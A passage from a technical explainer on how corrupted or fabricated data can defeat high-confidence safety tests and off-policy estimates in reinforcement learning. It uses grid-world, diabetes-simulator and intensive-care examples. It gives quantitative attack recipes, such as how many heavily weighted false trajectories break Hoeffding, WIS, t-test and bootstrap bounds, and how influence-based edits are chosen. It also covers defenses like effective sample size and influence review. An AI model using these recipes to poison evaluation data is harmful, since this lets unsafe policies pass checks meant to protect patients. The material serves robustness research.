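The first simulator is a grid of nine squares. A program starts in the top-left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom-right corner, discounted for each step it takes. The old policy has a true performance of 0.797 and the new one 0.728.

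The second is a Python version of a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. It models a patient whose insulin pump calculates a dose before each meal, using one setting (CR) for the carbohydrates in the meal and another (CF) for high blood sugar. A policy consists of two triangular probability distributions, one for CR, which can range from 5 to 50, and one for CF, which can range from 1 to 31. The return falls as blood sugar moves away from its best level. Here the old policy has a true performance of 0.218 and the new one 0.145.

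Each diabetes trajectory contains only one decision, the choice of CR and CF, so its weight is a single ratio. In the grid-world, the weight is a product of ratios over many moves. The attacker chooses the CR and CF with the highest ratio and claims a return of 1 for them.

Ozisik and Thomas estimated each policy's true performance by running it 10,000 times. In *Security Analysis of Safe & Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a poster on the same work, they say they picked the policies at random, so neither new policy came from a search for a good candidate.

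They then drew 1,500 true trajectories from the old policy, added k copies of the worst-case trajectory and calculated the lower bound. They averaged the results over 750 trials for values of k up to 150. In both simulators, the average bound first exceeded the old policy's performance at k = 49, when false trajectories made up 3.2% of the data. The test accepted the new policy in around 0% of trials when k was below 49 and in around 100% when k was 49 or more.

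### Why both simulators give 49

It looks like a strange coincidence that a grid puzzle and a model of human metabolism give the same number. The explanation is that i* cancels out. After the best attack, the lower bound is

L = ( n / (n + k) ) A + i* ( k / (n + k) − √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) ) ).

If i* is very large, the first term hardly matters, and the test accepts the new policy as soon as the bracket is positive. That happens when

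k > √( (n + k) ln(1/δ) / 2 ).

With n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 48.2, so 49 is the smallest number of false trajectories that breaks the test. The formula does not include i* or the performance of either policy.

In these simulators, any i* above about 170 gives exactly 49 false trajectories, and the actual values of i* were much larger. With 150 false trajectories, the average lower bound reached around 100 in the diabetes simulator and around 3 × 10²⁹ in the grid-world, although no policy can perform better than 1. These bounds imply that i* was roughly 2,000 in the diabetes simulator and 5 × 10³⁰ in the grid-world. In the grid-world, adding the 49th false trajectory raised the lower bound from about −5 × 10²⁶ to about 3 × 10²⁷.

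The paper gives 0.05 and 0.01 as typical values of δ but doesn't specify which one the experiments used. The formula gives 49 false trajectories for 0.05 and 60 for 0.01, so the value must have been 0.05 or very close to it. A much smaller δ would have helped little, since 106 false trajectories are enough to break the test even when δ is one in a million.

By the same figures, the test was of no practical use in either simulator even with clean data, because it rejected every policy. With 1,500 trajectories and an i* of 2,000, the margin is about 63, which not even a perfect policy could realistically overcome. Cutting the margin to 0.1 would take about 600 million trajectories in the diabetes simulator and 4 × 10⁶³ in the grid-world. Adding the false trajectories made the test accept every policy.

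A test that can accept good policies is harder to break. Its margin has to be small, so i* must be small relative to the amount of data, and the attacker has to overcome the performance gap between the two policies as well as the margin. In the ward, where i* is 9, the margin with 1,500 patients is 0.28 and the gap is 0.35, so the attacker needs 117 false records instead of 49.

### Why more data can make the test fail

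When i* is very large, the number of false trajectories needed grows only with the square root of n. The share needed therefore shrinks as the data set grows. These are the values at δ = 0.05:

| True trajectories (n) | False trajectories needed (k) | Share of all data |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16 | 9.6% |
| 1,500 | 49 | 3.2% |
| 15,000 | 151 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 388 | 0.39% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,225 | 0.12% |

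More true trajectories do help against a one-off fault. With 100,000 of them, the test would easily withstand 49 false ones.

If the fault persists, the corrupted share ε stays fixed as data accumulate. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a model of this kind. An adversary can replace the reward and next state in a record, but not the state or action.

With a share ε of N trajectories false, the lower bound is on average

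L = (1 − ε) J(π_e) + i* ( ε − √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ) ).

The square root is the statistical margin, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. The ε next to it is the bias from the false trajectories, which does not depend on N. With a small data set, the margin is larger than the bias, and the test rejects the bad policy. Once N exceeds ln(1/δ) / 2ε², the bias is larger, and the test accepts the policy if i* is very large. This happens at about 15,000 trajectories for ε = 1% and about 1.5 million for ε = 0.1%. As N grows further, the chance of accepting the bad policy approaches 100%, although the guarantee limits it to 5%.

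With a smaller i*, the test can tolerate some corruption indefinitely. As N grows, the lower bound approaches (1 − ε) J(π_e) + ε i*, which stays below J(π_b) as long as

ε < ( J(π_b) − J(π_e) ) / ( i* − J(π_e) ).

In the two-day ward this limit is about 4%. If treatment lasted ten days, i* would be 59,049, and the limit for a policy 0.1 worse than the doctors' would be about two false records in a million. In the grid-world the limit is around one in 10³², so any realistic error rate would eventually break the test.

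### Is the attack realistic?

All four reviewers supported publication, but one objected that the attack was only a worst-case stand-in for real data problems, and that it was hard to know how much worse it was. Ozisik and Thomas reply in the published paper that intensive-care records can contain major errors, and suggest that 49 trajectories could be a morning's data from an insulin pump with the wrong settings.

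Ozisik (2021), in *Concentration Inequalities in the Wild*, adds that insulin pumps can malfunction or run out of battery, and cites researchers who showed how an attacker could harm a patient by exploiting a pacemaker's security protocols. That attack targeted the patient, not data for a learning algorithm.

The ward example gives a rough answer to the reviewer's question about how much worse the attack is than an accident. Suppose again that an accident scrambles a record, setting its doses and score at random. With 1,500 true patients, the attacker can break the test with 117 records, while breaking it by accident would take about 1,600 scrambled ones. For a ten-day treatment, the attacker needs 49 records, compared with the more than 700,000 that an accident would typically have to scramble. Because Hoeffding's margin allows for the largest possible weight, it is wide enough to absorb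 errors with much smaller weights.

The figure of 49 is therefore a worst-case limit and a poor guide to how many random errors a test can withstand. The comparison with the insulin pump holds only if the faulty records combine the settings that most favour the new policy with perfect outcomes. A systematic fault could come close to this. For example, software that filled every gap with the same unusual dose and recorded a full recovery by default would produce many copies of one heavily weighted trajectory.

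In their summary, the reviewers asked Ozisik and Thomas to consider telling casual readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace medical oversight. The published paper includes such a statement.

### How many algorithms are affected?

The reviewer who questioned the attack's realism also called Seldonian reinforcement learning a niche, after finding that the papers behind it had few citations. Ozisik and Thomas answer that their analysis applies to any confidence interval calculated around IS estimates. Work on Seldonian methods has also continued. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) still uses concentration inequalities, a family that includes Hoeffding's, to obtain lower bounds on the performance of candidate policies.

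Hoeffding's inequality is a less typical choice. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that people use normal approximations instead. Thomas and colleagues used Student's t-test in one of their 2017 reinforcement learning algorithms. Ozisik, however, describes Hoeffding's inequality in *Research Statement* as the one that safety tests have used most recently.

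These alternatives need less clean data to accept a good policy, but fewer false trajectories can make them accept a bad one. A t-test bases its margin on the spread of the sample instead of on i*. If k copies of the attacker's trajectory dominate a sample of N, the average is about i*k / N and the margin at δ = 0.05 is about 1.645 i*√k / N. The lower bound becomes positive once √k exceeds 1.645, so three false trajectories are enough, however large the data set. At δ = 0.01 it takes six. The empirical Bernstein inequality, a strict bound that uses both the spread and i*, fails when 21 false trajectories are added to 1,500 true ones.

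In an online commentary on the paper, sheelabhadra objects that importance sampling requires the old policy to choose its actions partly at random, whereas many real controllers always respond to a given situation in the same way. The objection is weaker in medicine, because doctors vary in their choices. A controller that only occasionally departs from its usual action meets the requirement but is especially vulnerable to corrupted data. If the old policy takes an action once in a thousand times and the new policy always takes it, each such step multiplies the trajectory's importance weight by 1,000.

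Another reviewer asked about high-confidence algorithms that have no safety test, and guessed that they would not be robust either. Ozisik and Thomas did not analyse these. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) describes one such method, which estimates the rewards and next-state probabilities for each combination of state and action. It calculates an error limit for each estimate from the number of times the combination appears in the data. The estimates do not use importance weights, so one false record cannot count as much as thousands of true ones, but many combinations may appear only a few times. If one appears ten times with a reward of 0, and an attacker adds 90 records with a reward of 1, the estimated reward rises from 0 to 0.9 and the error limit shrinks to about a third.

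## A safety test broken by a single false trajectory

The figure of 49 false trajectories applies to ordinary importance sampling (IS). When Ozisik and Thomas ran the same experiment with weighted importance sampling (WIS), one false trajectory among 1,500 true ones broke the test in both simulators.

Designers often prefer WIS because it usually needs less data, and IS can be unusable on sepsis data. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a treatment policy from the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients and estimated its value on 50 random splits of the data. The true value had to lie between −100 and 100, but the unweighted estimates spread over a range many orders of magnitude wider. They therefore turned to weighted estimates, but warned that such a spread is a reason to distrust those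 too.

### How one trajectory outweighs 1,500

WIS is an average of returns in which each trajectory counts in proportion to its weight. Suppose the clean trajectories have a total weight W and give an estimate A. Adding one false trajectory with weight w and return 1 changes the estimate to

(WA + w) / (W + w).

If w is much larger than W, the clean data have little effect and the estimate is close to 1, the false trajectory's return. The result does not look wrong, because a WIS estimate lies between 0 and 1 even when the data are corrupted.

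In the grid-world, the old policy has a true performance of 0.797 and the new one 0.728. Suppose the 1,500 clean trajectories have an average weight of 1, which is its expected value, and give an estimate of exactly 0.728. With δ = 0.05 and returns between 0 and 1, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is about 0.032, so the test accepts the new policy once the estimate reaches 0.829. These are the effects of one false trajectory with a return of 1:

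| Weight of the false trajectory | WIS estimate | Lower bound | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.728 | 0.696 | Rejects |
| 100 | 0.745 | 0.713 | Rejects |
| 1,024 | 0.838 | 0.807 | Accepts |
| 10,000 | 0.965 | 0.933 | Accepts |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.968 | Accepts |

The smallest weight that breaks the test is about 880. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take an action, ten such actions in a row give a weight of 1,024. The largest possible weight in the grid-world was around 5 × 10³⁰, so one false trajectory pushed the bound to its limit of 0.968.

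In the diabetes simulator, a weight of about 209 would be enough, and the largest possible weight was roughly 2,000. By the same calculation, one false trajectory with that weight raises the estimate from 0.145 to about 0.63.

The test can be more fragile than this on real data, because much of the expected weight comes from rare trajectories that may be missing from the sample. If the clean weights average 0.1, a false trajectory in the grid-world needs a weight of just 88 to break it.

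An accidental error can also do this kind of damage, even if the recorded outcome is correct. In the AI Clinician's second database, about five patients in six survived. If a wrongly recorded dose gives a survivor an enormous weight, the WIS estimate moves close to the best possible return, just as it does under attack. For IS, the worst case was far more damaging than a typical accident. The difference is smaller for WIS, because once one weight exceeds the total of the others, increasing it further adds little.

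### Why WIS has only quasi-security

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to WIS because the terms of WIS depend on one another and can fall outside the range assumed for them. Written as an average over n trajectories, WIS has terms of the form n wᵢgᵢ / Σw. Ozisik and Thomas treat these terms as lying between 0 and 1. Their average does, but a single term can be as large as n. If patient D in the ward had a perfect score, that patient's term would be 3.24. In the grid-world, using the full range of 0 to 1,500 would widen the margin from 0.032 to about 47, and the test would never accept a policy.

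A WIS test can therefore exceed its stated error rate even on clean data. Suppose doctors give a drug to one patient in 1,000, and a new policy would give it to everyone. Half of those who receive the drug survive, compared with 80% of all patients under the doctors' policy. Among 1,500 patients, one or two will typically have received the drug, and WIS gives the other patients zero weight. If all who received it survived, the estimate is 1 and the lower bound is 0.968, so the test accepts the new policy. This happens about 25% of the time, although δ is 5%.

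Quasi-α-security guarantees only that an attack will not increase this rate, so a quasi-secure test could still accept the harmful policy a quarter of the time.

For WIS, Ozisik and Thomas's limit on how far k false trajectories can raise the lower bound is

α′ = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) − √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) ) + k i* / (i_min + k i*),

where i* is the largest possible weight and i_min the smallest. When i* is much larger than i_min, α′ is about 1, and no policy can reach a bar raised by that much.

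The formula can be very pessimistic, because it covers the case where the clean data have a total weight of only i_min. In the two-day ward, every patient has a weight of at least 1/9, so 1,500 patients have a total weight of at least 167. One false record can then raise the estimate by at most 0.05, whereas the formula gives 0.99.

### Is IS safer?

Ozisik and Thomas warn against concluding from the difference between 49 and 1 that IS is the safer estimator. They explain that WIS estimates performance more accurately, so a small change in its estimate is enough to make the new policy look better than the old one.

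The explanation is right that WIS starts close to the bar, since its lower bound on clean data is only 0.10 below it. But the change in the grid-world is not small, because one false trajectory moves the WIS estimate from 0.728 to almost exactly 1. IS, whose lower bound on clean data is around −10²⁹, withstands that trajectory because its margin also grows with i*. The trajectory raises the IS average by i* / 1,501, and the margin is about 47 times that increase.

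When the largest weight is small, WIS can be harder to break than IS. In the two-day ward, where no weight exceeds 9, an attacker needs 117 false records among 1,500 true ones to defeat the IS test. Defeating the WIS test takes 224, again assuming that the clean weights average 1 and the clean estimate is correct.

### Bootstrapped bounds

Sepsis researchers often use bootstrapping instead of Hoeffding's inequality. For example, Sivaraman and colleagues compared an AI policy with clinicians by applying WIS to 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, with 10,000 bootstrap samples. Ozisik and Thomas say their analysis extends to other concentration inequalities, but they do not cover bootstrapping.

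Assume each bootstrap sample contains as many trajectories as the original data, drawn at random with replacement. Assume also that a false trajectory has a return of 1 and so much weight that one copy dominates any sample it appears in. The lower bound is the 5th percentile of the estimates.

If the data contain N trajectories, a bootstrap sample omits a particular one with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is about 37% for large N. If the data contain k copies of the false trajectory, the sample omits all of them with probability about e⁻ᵏ.

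| Copies of the false trajectory | Bootstrap samples with none | Effect on the 5th-percentile bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Rises to the 14th percentile of the clean estimates |
| 2 | 14% | Rises to the 37th percentile of the clean estimates |
| 3 | 5.0% | At the tipping point |
| 4 | 1.8% | Jumps to about 1 |

A single false trajectory may barely change the bound, because more than a third of the bootstrap samples omit it and the 5th percentile falls among those clean samples. The median moves close to 1, because the other 63% of samples give estimates close to 1. With three copies of the false trajectory, almost exactly 5% of the samples are clean, so whether the bound falls among them depends on chance. With four copies, the bound is close to 1.

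In general, the bound fails once k exceeds ln(1/δ), so a 1st-percentile bound fails at five copies. A larger data set or more bootstrap samples would not change these numbers as long as one copy still dominates the estimate. Adding copies also makes the result look more certain. With one copy, the interval runs from the clean estimates up to 1, while with four it is very narrow and close to 1.

Some studies use a 95% interval with 2.5% in each tail, and its lower end would fail at four copies of the false trajectory. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses such intervals and resamples survivors and non-survivors separately. Separate resampling does not change the 37%, because the same calculation applies within each group. However, the assumption here that one large weight dominates the estimate may not hold for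 this paper, because it does not rely on WIS.

The dominance assumption is hard to meet in a large database, but long records can meet it. The AI Clinician's second database has 79,073 admissions. If one record shows the AI policy's preferred action at four steps where doctors choose it only 5% of the time, those steps multiply the record's weight by more than 150,000. If the other records have an average weight of 1, that is about twice their combined weight. One copy of this record would then pull the estimate about two-thirds of the way towards its own return.

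### Effective sample size

A common way to check whether a few trajectories dominate is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

If all n weights are equal, the ESS is n. If one weight is far larger than the rest combined, the ESS is close to 1. The four ward patients, with weights of 1/9, 1, 1 and 9, have an ESS of about 1.5. In the grid-world calculation, where every clean trajectory can have a weight of 1, adding a false one with a weight of 1,024 cuts the ESS from 1,500 to about 6.

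The ESS also limits how much a single trajectory can matter, because no trajectory can have more than 1/√ESS of the total weight. False trajectories must have about 37% of the total weight to break the grid-world test. One trajectory can reach that share only if the ESS is below about 7.3, and k trajectories can reach it together only if the ESS is below about 7.3k.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, cites a rule of thumb that the ESS should be at least 10% of the sample. If the grid-world test also required this, an attacker would need more than 20 false trajectories instead of one. The stroke policy's ESS was only 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

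Such low values are expected in sepsis. Gottesman and colleagues point out that a patient's record can contain up to 20 decisions, and few patients receive every treatment the new policy would choose. They found that a weighted estimator that also relied on a model of patients favoured the learned policy over the physicians, but the apparent advantage disappeared with a weighted estimator that used no such model.

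A low ESS shows that the conclusion depends on a few patients, whose records someone could check by hand. It does not show whether the data contain errors, because accurate records can also produce a low ESS when the new policy differs much from the doctors' choices. A rule that rejected every policy with a low ESS would reject many good ones.

The ESS is itself uncertain when researchers have to estimate the clinicians' policy. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022), which used sepsis records from MIMIC-III, reported an ESS for one policy of about 310 under one estimate of the clinicians' policy and 379 under another. For its main results, the paper estimated the clinicians' choices from the 100 most similar records. The smallest nonzero probability this method can give is 1%, so one rare match can multiply a patient's weight by up to 100.

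*Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of methods for managing heart pumps, recommends reporting the ESS next to every off-policy estimate. But a high ESS does not always mean the estimate is reliable. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* notes that evaluating the estimated clinicians' policy against itself gives every patient a weight of 1, so the ESS for 500 patients is 500. The ESS would be 500 even if the estimate of the clinicians' policy were wrong.

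## Small changes to a few percent of the records

The false trajectories discussed so far were entirely made up. Many real errors are smaller, such as a blood pressure recorded a few points too low. The harm they do depends on which records contain them, because some records affect an estimate far more than others. Statisticians measure this effect as *influence*. It can help an attacker choose which records to alter or an analyst choose which to check.

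### The influence of one record

The influence of a record is how far an estimate moves when someone removes that record or changes it slightly. For removal, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, give exact formulas. Let trajectory j have weight wⱼ and return gⱼ, and let W be the total weight of all n trajectories. Removing trajectory j changes the two estimates by

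IS: (IS − wⱼgⱼ) / (n − 1)

WIS: wⱼ (WIS − gⱼ) / (W − wⱼ).

For the four ward patients, IS is 0.70 and WIS is 0.25, and the formulas give these changes:

| Patient removed | Return | Weight | Change in IS | Change in WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1/9 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| D | 0.2 | 9 | −0.37 | +0.22 |

Patient D has the largest effect on both estimates, but in opposite directions. D's weighted return of 1.8 is far above the average, which raises the IS estimate. In WIS, D has 81% of the total weight and a poor score, which lowers the estimate. In a simulator of tumour growth, Gottesman and colleagues found that the most influential trajectories differed between estimators. A list of records to check is therefore valid only for the estimator used to produce it.

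For a small change, a record's influence is the rate at which WIS changes with that record's score. Raising D's score slightly raises WIS by 0.81 times that amount, while for A the factor is 0.01. An attacker who could raise one score by 0.05 would choose D and raise WIS by about 0.04.

### An attack built on influence

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general attack. The attacker can alter at most a share ε of the transitions, the single steps of a trajectory, and can move each one by at most a distance b, but cannot add or delete any. In the experiments, the attacker changes only the recorded states, not the actions or rewards. The attacker knows the data, the new policy and the estimation method. Lobo and colleagues consider this knowledge realistic in medicine, where researchers often publish models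 so that others can check them.

Finding the best possible attack is impractical. There are far too many sets of transitions to try, and each attempt would require refitting the models behind the estimate. The researchers therefore use a first-order approximation, which treats the estimate as a straight line near the original data:

change in estimate ≈ Σ Iᵢ · δᵢ

Here δᵢ is the edit to transition i, and Iᵢ holds the slopes of the estimate with respect to each number in that transition's state. Each transition contributes its own term, so the attacker can find the best edit for each one separately. The attacker computes all the slopes, selects the fraction ε of transitions whose slopes are largest, and moves each of these as far as allowed in the most damaging direction. The linear approximation is less accurate for larger edits, so if the full step does not work, a final search shortens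 it.

This attack may not be the strongest possible, so the errors it causes are a lower limit on the error an attacker could cause, while Ozisik and Thomas's α′ is an upper limit. An estimator that withstands this attack might still fail against a stronger one.

### Five estimators, five simulators

Lobo and colleagues attacked WIS and four other estimators:

- Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point, and divides by the number of trajectories.
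- Consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling (CPDIS) does the same but divides by the total weight at each step.
- Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) uses no importance weights. It fits a linear model that predicts future reward from the state and action.
- The weighted doubly robust estimator (WDR) starts from such a model and uses weighted records to correct its errors.

The simulators covered chemotherapy, HIV treatment, mountain car, balancing a pole on a cart, and moving across a grid. In each, the behaviour policy was the new policy with a few random actions mixed in. The table gives the percentage change in the estimate when each edit could be up to half the typical distance between two states. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over ten data sets.

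| Simulator | BRM | WIS | PDIS | CPDIS | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7 | 9–11 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 0–0.1 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.1–0.2 | 140–893 |
| Grid | 95–98 | 0 | 97–98 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Pole on cart | 0 | 0.02–0.05 | 4–41 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain car | 0.05–0.07 | 100 | 98–100 | 47–99 | 0.02–0.03 |

In their introduction, the researchers say that altering only 3–5% of the observed states caused the errors above 340% in HIV and above 100% in mountain car. The caption to the results gives the altered share as 1.0. This is probably a mistake, since a separate HIV experiment with 5% altered produced similar errors.

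Lobo and colleagues conclude that BRM, PDIS and WDR are generally the least robust, and WIS and CPDIS the most. They suggest that dividing by the total weight limits how much any one record can affect the estimate. PDIS does not do this, and its estimate for the cart-pole task changed by billions of percent.

In mountain car the ranking reverses. The paper does not explain why, but a rough calculation suggests that one or two trajectories made up nearly all of the total weight, in which case dividing by that total gives little protection. The data consisted of 250 trajectories of up to 150 steps, and the behaviour policy acted at random 5% of the time. If it picked evenly among the three actions at those times, only one or two full-length trajectories would match the new policy at every step. The other trajectories would have almost no weight, because the new policy always takes its preferred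 action. In the cancer simulator, with 30 steps and two actions, more than 200 of the 500 trajectories would match.

In the HIV and grid simulators, the attack was set to lower the estimate for a fairly good policy, so the danger was that the policy would be wrongly rejected. The largest HIV error therefore does not show that an attacker could get a bad policy accepted. In the other simulators, the attack raised the estimate.

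Random edits of the same size had little effect on any estimator. When Lobo and colleagues picked the transitions at random but moved each in its most damaging direction, the attack worked almost as well as the full version in the cancer and HIV simulators. The damage in these simulators came mostly from many edits pushing the estimate in the same direction, which a miscalibrated device can also do, unlike independent typing errors.

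The researchers also tested whether standard outlier detectors could find the edits. Against the attack on WDR, Local Outlier Factor caught at most 8% of the altered transitions. Isolation Forest caught all of them in the cancer simulator but also flagged 26% of the clean ones, so with 5% of the transitions altered, only about one flag in six would be correct. Discarding every trajectory with a flagged step would remove almost all the data, since nearly every 30-step trajectory would contain one.

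### Why WIS withstands edits but not inventions

WIS estimates barely changed in four of these five simulators, yet in Ozisik and Thomas's experiments a single fabricated trajectory defeated a WIS-based test. These results are compatible because the attackers can change different things. An attacker who can edit only the states can change how much each real return counts, but WIS remains an average of real returns. An attacker who can add trajectories can invent one with a perfect return and give it as much weight as the two policies allow.

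In the ward example, 1,500 patients whose records match the true averages give a WIS of 0.34. Suppose the policies depended on the patient's state, and small edits to that state could halve or double a patient's weight. An attacker who could do this to 75 patients (5%) would do best to halve the weights of 75 who received two high doses and did badly, which would raise WIS to 0.38. Adding 75 invented patients with two high doses and perfect scores instead would raise it to 0.54.

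Limiting the size of each edit does not always limit the change in weight this well. In a long trajectory, small edits at many steps can add up and give one record most of the total weight, even though its return is still real.

The two papers also measure different things. Lobo and colleagues report how far an estimate moves, without checking whether a safety test would fail.

### Errors in the estimated behaviour policy

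Edits to states can change WIS because the importance weights depend on the states. The new policy may prefer a different action in the altered state, and the estimated behaviour policy changes too. Lobo and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the behaviour policy from the records, as researchers working with medical data do. Editing one trajectory changes the fitted model and can alter the weights of unedited trajectories, whereas if the probabilities were known, the edit would affect only that trajectory's weight.

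The estimated probabilities have a minimum of 0.01, a common precaution that stops any single step from multiplying a weight by more than 100. The attacker can get around this by pushing many steps towards the minimum, since three such steps together multiply the weight by up to a million.

A poor model of how doctors choose treatments can make an estimate badly wrong even when every record is correct. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, tested this on a simulated map with trajectories of 15 steps. An average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could change the WIS estimate by more than 50%. Small errors compound over a trajectory. If the true probability is 0.30 and the model gives 0.24, each step makes the weight 1.25 times too large, and 15 steps make it about 28 times too large. WIS cancels an error that multiplies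 every weight equally, but real errors differ between patients, so they do not fully cancel.

Raghu and colleagues then compared models of how doctors treat sepsis by measuring the share of probability each gave to the wrong actions. For the least ill patients, this was 21% with a neural network and 13% with a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up how doctors treated the most similar patients. For the most severely ill, it was 43% with the neural network and 20% with the nearest-neighbour model. The models did worse on these patients partly because the data included fewer of them.

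The comparison favours the nearest-neighbour model, because the "true" probabilities also came from the treatment of similar patients. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second test in which they divided the patients into two groups and used the doctors' behaviour in one group as the new policy. They estimated its value from the other group and compared the estimate with the first group's actual returns. With a version of WIS, switching from the neural network to nearest neighbours cut the mean squared error from 4.04 to 2.48 for one division of the patients, and from 4.65 to 2.04 for another.

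With a doubly robust estimator, the choice made almost no difference, because most of the error came from the model of returns. Such estimators are meant to be right on average if either the behaviour policy or the model of returns is correct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation in which the estimate had no detectable bias when only the behaviour policy was wrong, but its typical error was nearly as large as when both were wrong.

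### Attacks on the learning step

An attacker can also use influence to decide how to edit the data from which a program learns its policy. In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) limit the total amount of editing across the data set instead of the size of each edit. Computing exact influence takes too much computation for large neural networks, so they use the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the value a model predicts at one step and the value implied by the next reward and state. They make the size of the edit to each transition proportional to this error.

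Qiu and colleagues tested the attack on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. In the most damaging setting for one cautious learning algorithm, the attack reduced the learned policy's score from 3,718 to 681, while random noise reduced it to 3,152. Editing the transitions with the largest errors by equal amounts reduced it to 929. Proportional edits did more damage than equal ones in 27 of 28 settings. They say the edits evade detection but report no detection results.

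A safety test on clean data still guards against such attacks. The evidence from deep networks requires careful interpretation. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that influence-based attacks work well on simpler models, but influence functions are often inaccurate for deep networks. Lobo and colleagues used linear models for their main results.

Influence is even harder to compute when a program collects data as it learns. *RL-IF* (2026) points out that changing one record then changes the policy, which changes the records the program collects afterwards.

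### Showing influential records to a doctor

Gottesman and colleagues check an estimate by calculating each transition's influence, which is how far the estimate would move if that transition were removed. They flag any transition whose removal would move it by more than 5%. Their main estimation method is fitted Q-evaluation, which here predicts a patient's future reward from similar patients who received the same treatment. They derived formulas that calculate influence without refitting the model for every removal.

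If no transitions are flagged, the estimate appears stable, though it could still be wrong for other reasons. Otherwise, an expert judges whether the flagged transitions are typical. No expert is needed if an influential transition leads to a state in which no similar patient received the new policy's treatment, because the data then cannot support an estimate.

The researchers first tried this in the cancer simulator, where they knew the right answer.

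| Data | What the method flagged | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Nothing | Under 1% |
| Too few records | A sequence with no similar records to continue it | 38% |
| Patients respond somewhat unpredictably | Several typical transitions | 8% |
| Patients respond very unpredictably | Several atypical transitions | 23% |

No doctor took part in this test. The researchers reasoned about what a doctor would conclude from the flagged transitions.

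They then worked with an intensive-care specialist on real MIMIC-III records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The new policy recommended whatever doctors had most often done for similar patients. They evaluated it on 6,863 transitions from 346 patients, and the method flagged six of the transitions.

One flagged transition, with an influence of 29%, showed a sharp fall in blood pressure that nobody treated. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after. The specialist concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. When the researchers replaced the reading with the last normal value, 80, the method no longer flagged the transition.

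In another case, the patient's consciousness and blood pressure suddenly worsened, but the record showed treatment only in the next time step. The specialist put this down to a wrong time stamp. Moving two fluid treatments one step earlier removed the flag. This was an isolated error, unlike the distortion from using 4-hour steps.

These results show that a specialist can find plausible errors by reading six transitions instead of thousands, but the policy's true value is unknown, so we can't tell whether the corrected estimate is more accurate. Corrections can also undermine a safety test. Reviewers who know which records lower the estimate may look harder for faults in those records, and the confidence bound does not account for this selective checking. Hiding from reviewers whether each record raises or lowers the estimate would reduce this risk.

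Experts' time is another constraint. *APRIL* (Mandyam, 2025) addresses a related task, in which experts judge what would have happened if patients had received different treatments. Because these judgments are expensive, the study used language models to produce them. In most cases the models' judgments improved the estimates, but beyond a certain number, adding more did not help.

### Records that hide one another

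Removing one record at a time can miss errors that occur together. Suppose 1,500 clean trajectories have a total weight of 1,500 and give a WIS estimate of 0.728. Adding two copies of a false trajectory, each with a return of 1 and a weight of a million, raises the estimate to almost exactly 1. Removing either copy changes it by only 0.0002, because the other still dominates. A 5% threshold would flag nothing, although removing both copies would restore the estimate to 0.728. The effective sample size would be about 2, which would reveal the problem.

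Statisticians call this masking. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) showed it in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* with a straight line fitted to 1,010 points. The main group of 1,000 points sloped downwards, but ten distant points made the fitted line slope upwards. Two methods that add up the influence of individual points chose some of the wrong points to remove and failed to find that removing ten could reverse the slope.

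A greedy method that repeatedly removes the most influential point and recalculates the influence of the rest found all ten. It would also work on the two false trajectories, because removing the second moves the estimate by 0.27 once the first is gone. Huang and colleagues found no realistic data on which the exact-removal version failed, although others have constructed artificial examples on which it does.

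Searching for influential groups of records no longer requires much computing power. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes a method that handles millions of observations on a single processor thread. The paper also warns that an attacker could use the same information to choose which records to add or remove.

### Rare events that look like errors

When extreme values are common in the data, a few records can have enormous influence even if nothing is wrong with them. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, developed a test of whether a group's influence is larger than chance would explain. They work out how large the greatest influence in a data set would normally be and compare the observed value with that. Their results apply to linear regression. Off-policy estimates, where importance weights often produce extreme values, would need a separate analysis.

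The specialist's first case shows how hard the judgment can be. If the low blood pressure was a real but harmless dip, the correction replaced a true reading with a false one. The problem is worse when a new policy recommends a treatment that doctors seldom use. The records of the few patients who received it are the only evidence about it, so they are highly influential. Removing them as outliers would leave no way to evaluate the policy.

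## Capping the importance weights

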